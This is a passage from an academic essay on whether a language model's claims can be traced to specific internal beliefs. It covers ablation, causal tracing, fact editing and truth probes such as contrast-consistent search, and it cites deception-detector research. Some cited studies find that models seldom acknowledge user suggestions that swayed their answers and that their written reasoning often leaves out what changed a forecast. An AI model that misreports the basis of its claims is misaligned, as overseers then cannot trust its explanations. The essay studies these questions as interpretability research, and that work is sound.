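Other critics deny that ordinary psychology assumes modularity. Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, argues that common sense requires at most that something in the head implements beliefs, which no discovery about networks could refute. Egan points out that six-year-olds can competently explain people's behavior by their beliefs, apparently without any view about how brains store beliefs. Andy Clark and Daniel Dennett go further. On Dennett's account, a thing has beliefs if we can reliably and extensively predict its behavior by attributing beliefs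 to it, whatever is inside it. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (1994), a review of Clark's book, Stich did not accept this. But Stich, who had made the original argument with two co-authors, conceded that philosophers on every side, himself included, had been guessing about what ordinary people assume, and that the question needs empirical work.

This defense may show that models can have beliefs, but it doesn't help much with finding the basis of a claim. Clark rejects the idea that beliefs have to be straightforward causes. If he is right, a model could believe that the museum is closed, in the sense that the belief predicts what it does, while there is no fact about which belief produced its claim. A log of reasons needs beliefs to be separate causes, even if common sense doesn't.

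### What current models do to the argument

The evidence that language models represent individual propositions separately is mixed, and it is strongest for propositions about the model's current input. In the Othello and binding-subspace experiments, researchers could change a representation on its own even though it was spread over many numbers. This is roughly the discovery that Ramsey and colleagues said would undermine their argument. The experiments also support Egan, because the changes affected the output. But they cover only board positions and short passages about a few people, and the researchers knew in advance which propositions to look for.

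The results are weaker for propositions stored in the weights. The Eiffel Tower edit failed when the prompt began with Rome, and Chalmers adds that such edits seem to depend on words more than concepts, with "cheese" and "fromage" handled quite separately. So the edited part is separable from much else in the network, but it is narrower than an ordinary person's belief.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found separation on a much larger scale. They identified the neurons that language models use for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. These neurons overlapped for tasks that rely on the same brain network in humans and were distinct for tasks that rely on different ones. This kind of modularity would not help separate Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train, because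 reasoning about either is the same kind of task.

In some cases, a network may contain no separate belief to find. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a chess program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. It may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside so that another can attack. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may contain nothing that represents them, because each one results from a separate search. They don't think a language model is likely to work in exactly this way, and the example shows only that a stable pattern in behavior need not have a common internal cause.

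Still, some patterns in a language model's behavior may have common causes even if the model has no readable sentence for each. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire what the philosopher Martin Davies calls tacit knowledge. Davies's related account of thought requires a single internal state behind all the inferences that involve a given concept. If the Monday rule worked like this, one state might lead the model from "Monday" to "closed" in many conversations. That state could be the basis of a claim even if it never appeared as an activation that meant "the museum shuts on Mondays".

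So a model may have an identifiable basis for some claims and not for others. If the assistant read both a notice about a burst pipe and a list of opening hours, it may well represent the two facts separately, and if so, there is an answer to which one it used. If it says that museums are pleasant on a rainy day, the remark may reflect the diffuse effect of thousands of texts, with no single belief behind it. A method needs to be able to report that it found no separate basis, because one that always names a belief would be wrong about claims like the museum remark, however well it handled the others.

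### Several sets of beliefs that fit the evidence

Even if a model's internal states were perfectly separable, it might still be unclear which propositions they represent. W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that incompatible translations of a language could fit everything its speakers do, and Donald Davidson developed the problem for beliefs. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's 2026 meeting in Utrecht, raises it against Chalmers's proposal for thought logging. The abstract starts from interpretivism, the view that a system's beliefs and desires are those attributed by whichever interpretation makes the most rational sense of its behavior and internal organization. If several incompatible interpretations do this equally well, there may be no unique sequence of beliefs for a log to record, and the log's contents would depend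 on choices the interpreter made beforehand.

The leading question about the museum produces such a tie, because a model that wants to inform the user and one that only wants to please would write the same sentence from opposite beliefs. Smith and colleagues explain why this problem is worse for language models than for animals. We can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and so can often infer what it believes from what it does. A language model's desires are as uncertain as its beliefs. In ordinary conversation it also does little except produce text, so there may be no action to compare with its words.

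But if two interpretations fit one sentence equally well, that only means the evidence so far doesn't settle the question. They make different predictions about what the model will write if the user hopes the museum is open, and about whether it will try to buy a ticket. Concluding that there is no fact about what the model believes requires assuming that the interpretations would still fit equally well after every possible test, including every intervention on the network, and that nothing beyond the best interpretation determines what a system believes. Someone who thinks that a state gets its content partly from what caused it can reject the second assumption. According to the abstract, the problem depends on interpretivism, and one must either give up that view or justify stricter constraints on interpretation.

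Studying a network alone also may not reveal what its beliefs are about. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. A person there could be internally identical to someone on Earth and yet have beliefs about a different substance. Chalmers accepts that the same may be true of AI systems, in which case an interpreter would need to know about a system's surroundings as well as its computations.

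The best case for there being no fact about what someone believes concerns the fine detail of the belief. Smith and colleagues imagine arriving at the office and realizing that they have left a keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on a flat surface somewhere, although they clearly don't believe that they have it with them. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether the model's Monday rule concerns this museum or museums in general. It could still be a fact that the claim came from that rule and not from the web page, and someone trying to correct the model needs to know that.

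A question about belief may also lack an answer because it leaves out the context. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit it wasn't. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think the first prompt probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, "What does Gemini believe it is?" has no single answer, though it may have one for each conversation. Chalmers suggests treating unstable answers like "in-between believing" in people, who sometimes have no definite belief but lean different ways depending on the circumstances.

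Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, show in numbers how much depends on the constraints. In each of three domains, they asked language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases. In the medical domain, for example, each case was a patient who might have chronic kidney disease, and the questions asked for probabilities or for decisions such as whether to order a test. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers by a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. With no limits on how beliefs lead to answers, success would mean nothing, because a single real number can encode any behavior at all. So they used a simple rule for yes-or-no decisions:

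logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z).

Here aⱼ is the model's decision on question j, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The numbers αⱼ and βⱼ describe how the model treats that question in every case. Under this rule, the probability of a decision can only rise or only fall as the belief gets stronger. Even with this limit, beliefs inferred from some answers predicted the others well. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the actual answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Predictions for less capable models were much worse. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

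This is good evidence against the idea that any attribution of beliefs to capable models is as good as any other. It isn't evidence about causes, since z summarizes behavior and need not correspond to any one state in the network. The decisions also leave part of the belief undetermined. If one doubles logit(z) in every case and halves every βⱼ, the rule predicts the same decisions, but a degree of belief of 0.6 becomes about 0.69. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the probabilities a model states are centered on its degree of belief. This convention is sensible, but a different one would give different numbers. The order of the cases stays the same on either scale, so one could record in a log that the model considers one patient more likely to be ill than another without relying on the convention, but not that it considers the illness 60% likely.

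## What it means for a claim to depend on a proposition

### Removing and reversing a proposition

A claim depends on an internal proposition if changing the proposition, and nothing else, would change how likely the model is to make the claim. If c is the claim, x the text in the model's context and p the internal proposition, the effect of p is

E(p) = Pr(c | x) − Pr(c | x, p removed).

In the version of the museum example without a web page, suppose the assistant has a 0.95 probability of saying that the museum is closed, but only a 0.30 probability once an experimenter removes its belief that today is Monday. The effect of that belief is 0.65. A negative effect would mean that the belief made the claim less likely. The experimenter must hold the text, the weights and any internal states that don't result from p fixed. States that do result from p must be free to change, since p can affect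 the output only through them.

The claim c can be worded in different ways, so its probability has to cover both "The museum is closed today" and "It's shut today." Researchers can add up the probabilities of a list of wordings, but the result then depends on which wordings they list. Alternatively, they can have the model answer many times and count the answers that make the claim.

The definition follows David Lewis's 1973 theory of causation, in which one event depends on another if the first would happen given the second but not without it. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers mostly take this theory for granted.

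Decoding a proposition from a model's activations is only weak evidence that a claim depends on it. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small model answer yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. Simple readouts of its activations correlated at 0.93 or better with how strongly the model leaned toward "yes". Steering the activations shifted this leaning but did not reliably change the model's written answer.

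Reversing a proposition is a different experiment from removing it. Without the belief that the museum is closed, the model may have no view on the matter, whereas reversing the belief gives it a reason to say "open". Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put both changes on one scale. They asked four models for true-or-false verdicts on pairs of statements that differed in a single attribute. If a component has the value a on one statement and a′ on its partner, they set it to

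a(λ) = m − (λ/2)(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2.

At λ = 1, the component keeps its normal value. At λ = 0, it takes the midpoint of its values for the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them. At λ = −1, it takes its value for the other statement. In each model, reversing one or two neurons (λ = −1) cut the margin in favor of the correct verdict by 53% to 57%.

Many researchers remove a component by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset. How much either choice changes the component can vary widely with the data. Two experiments that report removing the same component may therefore have changed it by quite different amounts, so an effect size means little unless the researchers specify what they replaced the component with.

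### Necessary and sufficient causes

A proposition can be necessary for a claim without being sufficient, or the other way round. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains how to test for necessity and sufficiency by copying activations between two runs. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". If copying an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run stops the model from answering "Rome", the activation it replaced was necessary for that answer. If copying an activation from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run makes the model answer "Rome", the copied activation was sufficient, given everything else in the Louvre run.

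The model needs both the rule about Mondays and today's date to conclude that the museum is closed, so the two work like the inputs of an AND gate. Removing either one prevents the conclusion, so a test for necessity finds both. Adding only one of them to a run that has neither changes nothing, so a test for sufficiency finds neither. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes how a search that restores components one at a time can also miss one input of an AND gate. If restoring the first component has no effect, the search rules it out but leaves it restored, so it finds only the component it tests second.

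The calendar and the web page work more like an OR gate, because either would be enough for the model to say the museum is closed. Removing just one doesn't change the claim, but adding either one to a run with neither produces it. A researcher who only removes them one at a time would therefore miss both causes.

### Two beliefs that would each be enough

Removing one belief at a time can be badly misleading. Suppose the model has a calendar belief (the museum shuts on Mondays and today is Monday) and also believes the closure notice on the web page.

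| Beliefs left in place | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 |
| Web page only | 0.93 |
| Calendar only | 0.92 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing the calendar belief alone lowers the probability by 0.02, and removing the web-page belief alone lowers it by 0.03, but removing both lowers it by 0.85. Testing only single removals would therefore suggest, wrongly, that neither belief matters.

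One remedy is to average each belief's effect over both orders of removal. Removing the calendar belief first lowers the probability by 0.02. Removing it second lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.10, a drop of 0.82, so the average is 0.42. For the web-page belief, the drops are 0.03 and 0.83, and the average is 0.43. These averages are Shapley values, which come from game theory and always add up to the total drop, here 0.85. Of that total, 0.80 appears only when both beliefs are removed, and the method splits it equally between them.

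The averages correct the mistaken conclusion that neither belief matters, but they don't show what happened in the original run. Mueller uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. In *overdetermination*, both rocks hit at the same moment, and either alone would have broken the bottle. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's does nothing, although it would have broken the bottle a moment later. The model may likewise have used both beliefs, or it may have used only the web page, with the calendar belief like the one Clouseau held but did not use. The table could be the same in both cases, and so the averages would be too.

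A further experiment could distinguish the two possibilities by removing the web-page belief while holding the calendar belief's contribution at its level in the original run. If the claim stayed likely, the calendar belief had already been contributing enough to produce it. If the claim became unlikely, then in the earlier experiment the calendar belief's contribution had grown large enough only after the web-page belief was removed.

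All of this assumes that someone thought to test the calendar and the web page together. Ten candidate beliefs have 1,024 combinations, and a cause that nobody has listed can keep the claim likely in all of them. However, Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, although preemption already had documented examples. The contributions of several components usually add up, so removing any one of them has some visible effect.

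### Backups and counterweights

The best-known example of preemption comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Much of its preference for "Mary" over "John" comes from three attention heads (units of the attention component). *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes this preference by only 0.28, from an original margin of 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing these backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together.

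Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any measure that examines components one at a time in the intact model. They therefore removed the main heads first and ranked the others by how much their importance grew. This ranking identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they froze the heads they had found at their original outputs to prevent them from compensating, removing the main heads did severe damage.

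Ahmad and colleagues dispute that such components lie dormant. In their true-or-false task, the contribution of a downstream component r to the verdict followed a straight line,

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where λ is the setting of the main neurons and own_r is whatever r contributes independently of them. If γ_r is negative, r is a *counterweight*, which works against the main signal all the time. Removing the signal removes the opposition too, and from the outside this looks like repair. Of the 81 components they tested downstream of the main neurons, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the responses at settings in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

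The straight line is hard to reconcile with a backup that switches on when the main signal fails, at least for these components. It also changes how to interpret a small drop after a single removal. The claim may have survived because a second belief supported it, or because something stopped suppressing it. Only a second belief would give the claim another basis.

Also, the last step in a chain may not depend on the first, even when each step depends on the one before it. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would have survived without any boulder. Similarly, a dubious web page might prompt the model to check the date, and the date might lead it to say that the museum is closed, even though without the page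 it would have said so from memory. So every link in a reason log or an attribution graph could be correct even if the claim doesn't depend on the first entry.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the method that made interventions on factual claims popular. *Causal tracing* looks for the activations that carry a fact from the prompt to the answer. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer should be "Seattle", it takes three runs:

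1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its activations at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back the saved activation at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

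The total effect of the corruption is P(clean) − P(corrupted), where P is the probability of the right answer. The indirect effect of the restored activation is P(restored) − P(corrupted). Repeating the restored run for every token and layer shows where restoring a single activation raises P.

Across 1,000 factual statements, the average total effect in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this came from the component that processes each token separately, and little came from attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that this component, in the middle layers, retrieves facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name. They then developed a way to change single facts by editing the component's weights.

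The map can miss components that matter, because restoring an activation tests only whether that activation is sufficient. If the model needs two components together, as in an AND gate, restoring one of them may have no effect. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, an activation saved from a middle layer already contains the results of all the clean computation before it. Restoring it may therefore bring back a fact that the model recalled in an earlier layer.

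### Why successful edits are weak evidence

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing the fact should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, the usual layer to edit, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

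The edits worked almost everywhere, with average scores above 96% at every layer except the last, which may have left tracing little to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained much less, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. They suggest this is because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

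The result undermines the common practice of confirming a fact's location by showing that an edit there changes the output. It doesn't refute causal tracing, because tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing is used to find what carried the fact in a particular run, while editing is used to find what could make the model say something else. Finding the basis of a claim means answering the first question.

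*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) strengthened this criticism. Earlier researchers had used probes to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and steered those heads to make its answers more truthful. With their method, steering the selected heads worked far better than steering random ones. Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each location, and editing random heads often worked as well as editing the selected ones. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. For five of these, editing that head alone was as effective as retraining the whole model, although probes had not been especially accurate on any of the five.

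Later results on tracing are mixed. In a few examples from GPT-2 XL, *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found more stability on average, with tracing pointing to the same general region in ordinary language models and in models that fill in masked words in any order. But the best layers for editing overlapped only partly with that region, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing them.

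If adding a strong enough vector makes the model say "open", that is poor evidence that the model had relied on the place where we added it. The evidence is better if removing something already active in the run changes the claim and equally large changes elsewhere do not.

### Removing supplied text

Deleting text from the prompt is much easier than removing a proposition from a network. The experimenter knows exactly what was removed, so the change in the output gives a known answer for checking other methods. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, used such deletions to check whether models correctly report what they relied on. They gave models questions together with, for example, a user's suggested answer, and asked them to end with a line naming any information the answer relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. When the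 model had originally given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if at most one of the four reruns produced that answer, and as non-influential if at least three did.

Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 (guessing would score 0.50). Nine of them acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of cases, but it also credited the user in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. Training on the results of such deletions raised the scores of four smaller open models to between 0.85 and 0.90. So models can learn to report this kind of dependence, though that doesn't show that they do it by introspection.

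Redundant causes are a problem for this test too. In the table above, the model still outputs "closed" with probability 0.92 without the web page. At least three of four reruns would therefore agree about 97% of the time, and the page would count as non-influential even if the model had relied on it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and say they measure dependence, not internal reliance.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, combined deletions with measurements of a model's internal activations. They studied an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts events from news articles and states a probability for its answer. They removed one article in 1,303 cases and inserted a misleading one in 489. They applied a probe, trained to predict whether the forecast would turn out correct, to the activations before and after each change. Across all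 1,792 cases, the size of the shift in the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the shift in the stated probability. Changes in the written reasoning had a correlation of only 0.215 with the forecast shifts.

The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second covers only the removals. It also comes from a measure of how much the wording changed, which only roughly indicates whether the argument changed. The 460 removals that moved the forecast by more than five percentage points are more informative. In 107 of them, the reasoning did not change beyond ordinary variation, yet the probe moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. Unmentioned influence was less common with the misleading articles, which models followed without mentioning in only 2.5% of the questions.

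The probe detected a change in the model's confidence but not its cause. It gives one number for how likely the answer is to be correct, and that number could fall in the same way whichever article was missing. The researchers knew the cause because they had removed the article themselves.

Both studies reveal more about supplied text than about stored beliefs. No deletion from the prompt can remove the Monday rule, which is stored in the weights. The reruns without the closure notice show what the model says when it has to rely on stored knowledge, but not which stored belief it relies on. In Chalmers's terms, the experimenter controls a source of active judgments but leaves the dispositional ones in place. Deletion is a coarse test even for supplied text, because deleting an article removes every proposition the model took from it at once, along with its names, tone and length. To find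 out which of those propositions mattered, or to test a stored belief, researchers have to change activations or weights, and they are then much less sure what they have removed.

### When a claim is settled

The effect of removing a belief depends on when in the text it is removed. If an experimenter removes the calendar belief before the model writes anything, the model may say that the museum is open. If the experimenter waits until the model has written "The museum is closed", the word "closed" is already part of the input, so the removal can hardly affect the claim, and any belief the claim was based on will look irrelevant.

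Zhang and colleagues measured how early a model's preference settles. They asked it, for instance, whether the sum of four numbers was even, and required a five-line response with the verdict at the end. At each token before the verdict they computed

δ = log Pr(yes) − log Pr(no),

using the probabilities the model would give to each verdict if it had to state one at that point. They counted the preference as settled once it favored the eventual answer by a clear margin (at least 88% to 12%) and never switched again. On average this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict became readable. The preference settled on the model's eventual answer whether or not that answer was right, so it cannot serve as a test of truth.

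A model may already have a preference before it starts to reason, as in Du and colleagues' experiments. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger forecasting model answer immediately, and on 67% of the test questions it gave the same answer as it usually did after reasoning. Reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from activations whether a model would call an external tool, sometimes before it had produced any reasoning tokens. Steering along the direction they had found reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the task. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision. The higher figures suggest that the early activations contributed to the decision, though by Wang and Veitch's argument they don't show that the model normally makes the decision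 in those activations.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats it as established that activations can encode answers before any reasoning appears, but this isn't true of every decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that can act or abstain. For the first three quarters of the reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, little better than the 0.63 of a baseline that used only the text. At the end of the reasoning, their AUROC jumped to 0.98. The model may have decided late, or, as the paper notes, the probe may have detected a conclusion the model had just written down.

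Researchers can use a model's behavior, without a probe, to find the reasoning step at which its final answer becomes fixed. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes cutting off the reasoning after each step and making the model answer. This takes up to n + 1 extra runs for n steps, so the paper also trains probes to detect that step in a single pass.

In a claim as short as "The museum is closed today", the decisive word comes fourth. If the model's preference for "closed" over "open" settles even a few tokens ahead, it does so before the sentence begins, perhaps while the model is still processing the user's question. A search for the basis of the claim therefore has to cover activations from before the claim as well as those at its own tokens, and the removals have to start early enough that the model can still say "open".

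## Probes trained on contrast pairs

Researchers use truth probes to test whether a model represents its own claim as true. These probes are hard to train because a probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and true statements can differ from false ones in many ways besides truth.

### From a claim to a pair of activations

To test the claim "The museum is closed today", an experimenter turns it into a yes-or-no question and adds each answer: "Is the museum closed today? Yes" and "Is the museum closed today? No". The two versions are almost identical, but only one is true. The experimenter runs the model on each version separately and records the activation at the last token. If the claim depended on a conversation or a web page, that text has to come before the question in both runs.

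In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used contrast pairs to look for what a model knows without giving the probe any correct answers. They wanted a method that would still work on questions people can't reliably answer.

The two activations in a pair differ for two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth is of interest, so the experimenter collects many pairs about different questions and removes the average effect of the final word:

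φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺, φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

Here φ(x⁺) is the activation for a "Yes" text, μ⁺ is the average activation over the "Yes" texts, and φ(x⁻) and μ⁻ are the same for "No". Suppose that along some direction "Yes" contributes 5 and "No" contributes −5, while truth adds 1 and falsehood subtracts 1. The "Yes" texts are then at 6 if true and 4 if false, and their average is 5 if half of them are true. The "No" texts are at −4 if true and −6 if false, with an average of −5. Subtracting each group's average leaves every true text at 1 and every false text at −1.

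The subtraction works only if the right answer varies. If it were always "Yes", all the "Yes" texts would have the value 6, their average would be 6, and subtracting it would remove the truth signal.

### Contrast-consistent search

The probe itself is simple. It multiplies the normalized activation by a list of weights θ, adds a number b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b).

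*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) chooses θ and b without labels, by minimizing a loss that Burns and colleagues derived from how truth behaves. For one pair, the loss is

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the probabilities of the two answers add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second, the confidence loss, is small when the probe gives at least one of the answers a probability near zero. Without it, the probe could make the consistency loss zero by giving every answer a probability of 0.5.

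Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.8 to "Yes, the museum is closed" and 0.3 to "No". The consistency loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, so the total loss is 0.10. Assigning 0.5 to both would give a total loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and assigning 1 to one and 0 to the other would give a total loss of 0. The probe's overall score for "closed" is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which here is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75.

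Swapping the probabilities, to 0.3 for "Yes" and 0.8 for "No", would leave the loss at 0.10, so the loss can't be used to tell which end of the direction means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues tried both interpretations and kept the more accurate one, which requires some labels. They also describe a way to choose without labels, using statements joined with "and".

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for any general preference for one answer. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unusual format may have caused the drop.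 The result therefore doesn't establish that the probe could detect what the model knew when the model said something else. Burns and colleagues did not test a model that was lying. They noted that the method requires a model that actively evaluates whether its input is true, and that nobody knew when models do this.

### Supervised truth probes

A supervised truth probe can be trained with a standard loss function. Researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, record the model's activation at the end of each, and train a classifier to predict the label. A simpler version uses the direction from the average false activation to the average true one. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published influential probes of this kind, trained on statements about topics such as the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words. Researchers often add the negation of each statement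 to the training data, because otherwise the probe may learn a direction that mixes truth with whether the sentence is affirmative, and then fail on sentences containing "not".

These probes detect more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares them with a classifier that uses only a statement's words. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the word-based classifier was right about negated statements on Spanish vocabulary 50% of the time, which is chance. Marks and Tegmark's probes were right 96% and 99% of the time in two Llama 2 models. But after training only on statements that one number is larger than another, the probe for the smaller model was right about 7% of statements that one number is *smaller* than another. It was wrong too often to have found truth, and had probably learned something about the order of the numbers.

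A probe trained with labels can be considerably more accurate than CCS. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the supervised probe was right 83.7% of the time. But the labels record what the researchers know. If a model has learned a common misconception, the correct label won't match the model's belief. CCS was attractive because it doesn't use labels and so seemed to avoid this problem.

### Why consistency does not single out truth

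CCS could avoid labels because Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to pass the consistency test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions passes it. Take any such feature, for example whether the question has an even number of letters, and let h(q) be 1 if question q has it and 0 if not. Now define a probe by

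p(x⁺) = h(q), p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The consistency loss is [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = 0. The confidence loss is also zero, because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is zero. So this probe has the lowest possible loss, the same as a perfect truth probe, but its score for each question depends only on whether the number of letters is even.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. It corrects the confidence term, which favors low probabilities without justification, to the square of the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The pair (0.8, 0.3) then has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Changing each probability p to 1 − p gives (0.2, 0.7), which has the same loss, but the score for "closed" falls from 0.75 to 0.25. The same change can be made for any selection of questions, so any probe can be turned into one that gives any desired set of answers with exactly the same loss.

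The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A linear probe may be unable to count letters from an activation. Many probes have low loss, and the one CCS finds depends on what is prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions.

In one experiment, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, had to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. When half of the prompts ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes had learned to tell the two words apart perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character named Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and included her opinion of the review, chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, Alice gave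 no opinion on the text, but the prompt showed that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers, although they differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that in the version with a stated opinion, the probes might have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one in Alice's opinion, rather than what she believed.

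That alternative also helps explain why Alice's opinion doesn't cancel out when the probe compares the two halves of a pair, even though it is the same in both. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that networks also represent combinations of features. For example, although "banana" appears in both halves, "banana together with *positive*" appears in only one. They therefore sorted the pairs into clusters of similar prompts and normalized each cluster separately. When prompts contained distracting words, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 in a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.94 for a supervised probe. They say the method can't separate what a model knows from what it simulates a character knowing.

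### What became of the unsupervised approach

Later work has mostly supported Farquhar and colleagues' reply to the original paper and explained why CCS works when it does.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, showed that the probe's answer depends only on the difference between the two activations in a pair. The probe answers "Yes" if θ · (φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) is positive. They also advise against reading the probe's outputs as probabilities. In one model, a probe whose outputs clustered around 0.5 was right 97.8% of the time, while another with outputs much further from 0.5 was right 52.3% of the time. Several other loss functions worked about as well, and Fry and colleagues attribute the success of CCS to the contrast pairs.

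Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed one term of the loss at a time. On five datasets where CCS normally works well, probes trained with only the consistency term were right 60% to 70% of the time, while probes trained with only the confidence term were right 81% to 100% of the time. The consistency term, which expresses the logic of negation, therefore contributed less than the confidence term, which was meant to prevent a trivial solution. They found that the confidence term moves the probe toward directions along which the activations vary most. In a carefully made set of contrast pairs, truth is often one of those directions. If something else varies more, as in the experiments with Alice, the confidence term moves the probe toward that instead of truth.

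*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and other methods on Llama 3.1 models. These included supervised probes trained on an easy task in the hope that they would work on a harder one. One of the harder tasks was to pick which of two solutions to a math problem was correct. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On political statements, nearly every method tracked the statement's political leaning more closely than its accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

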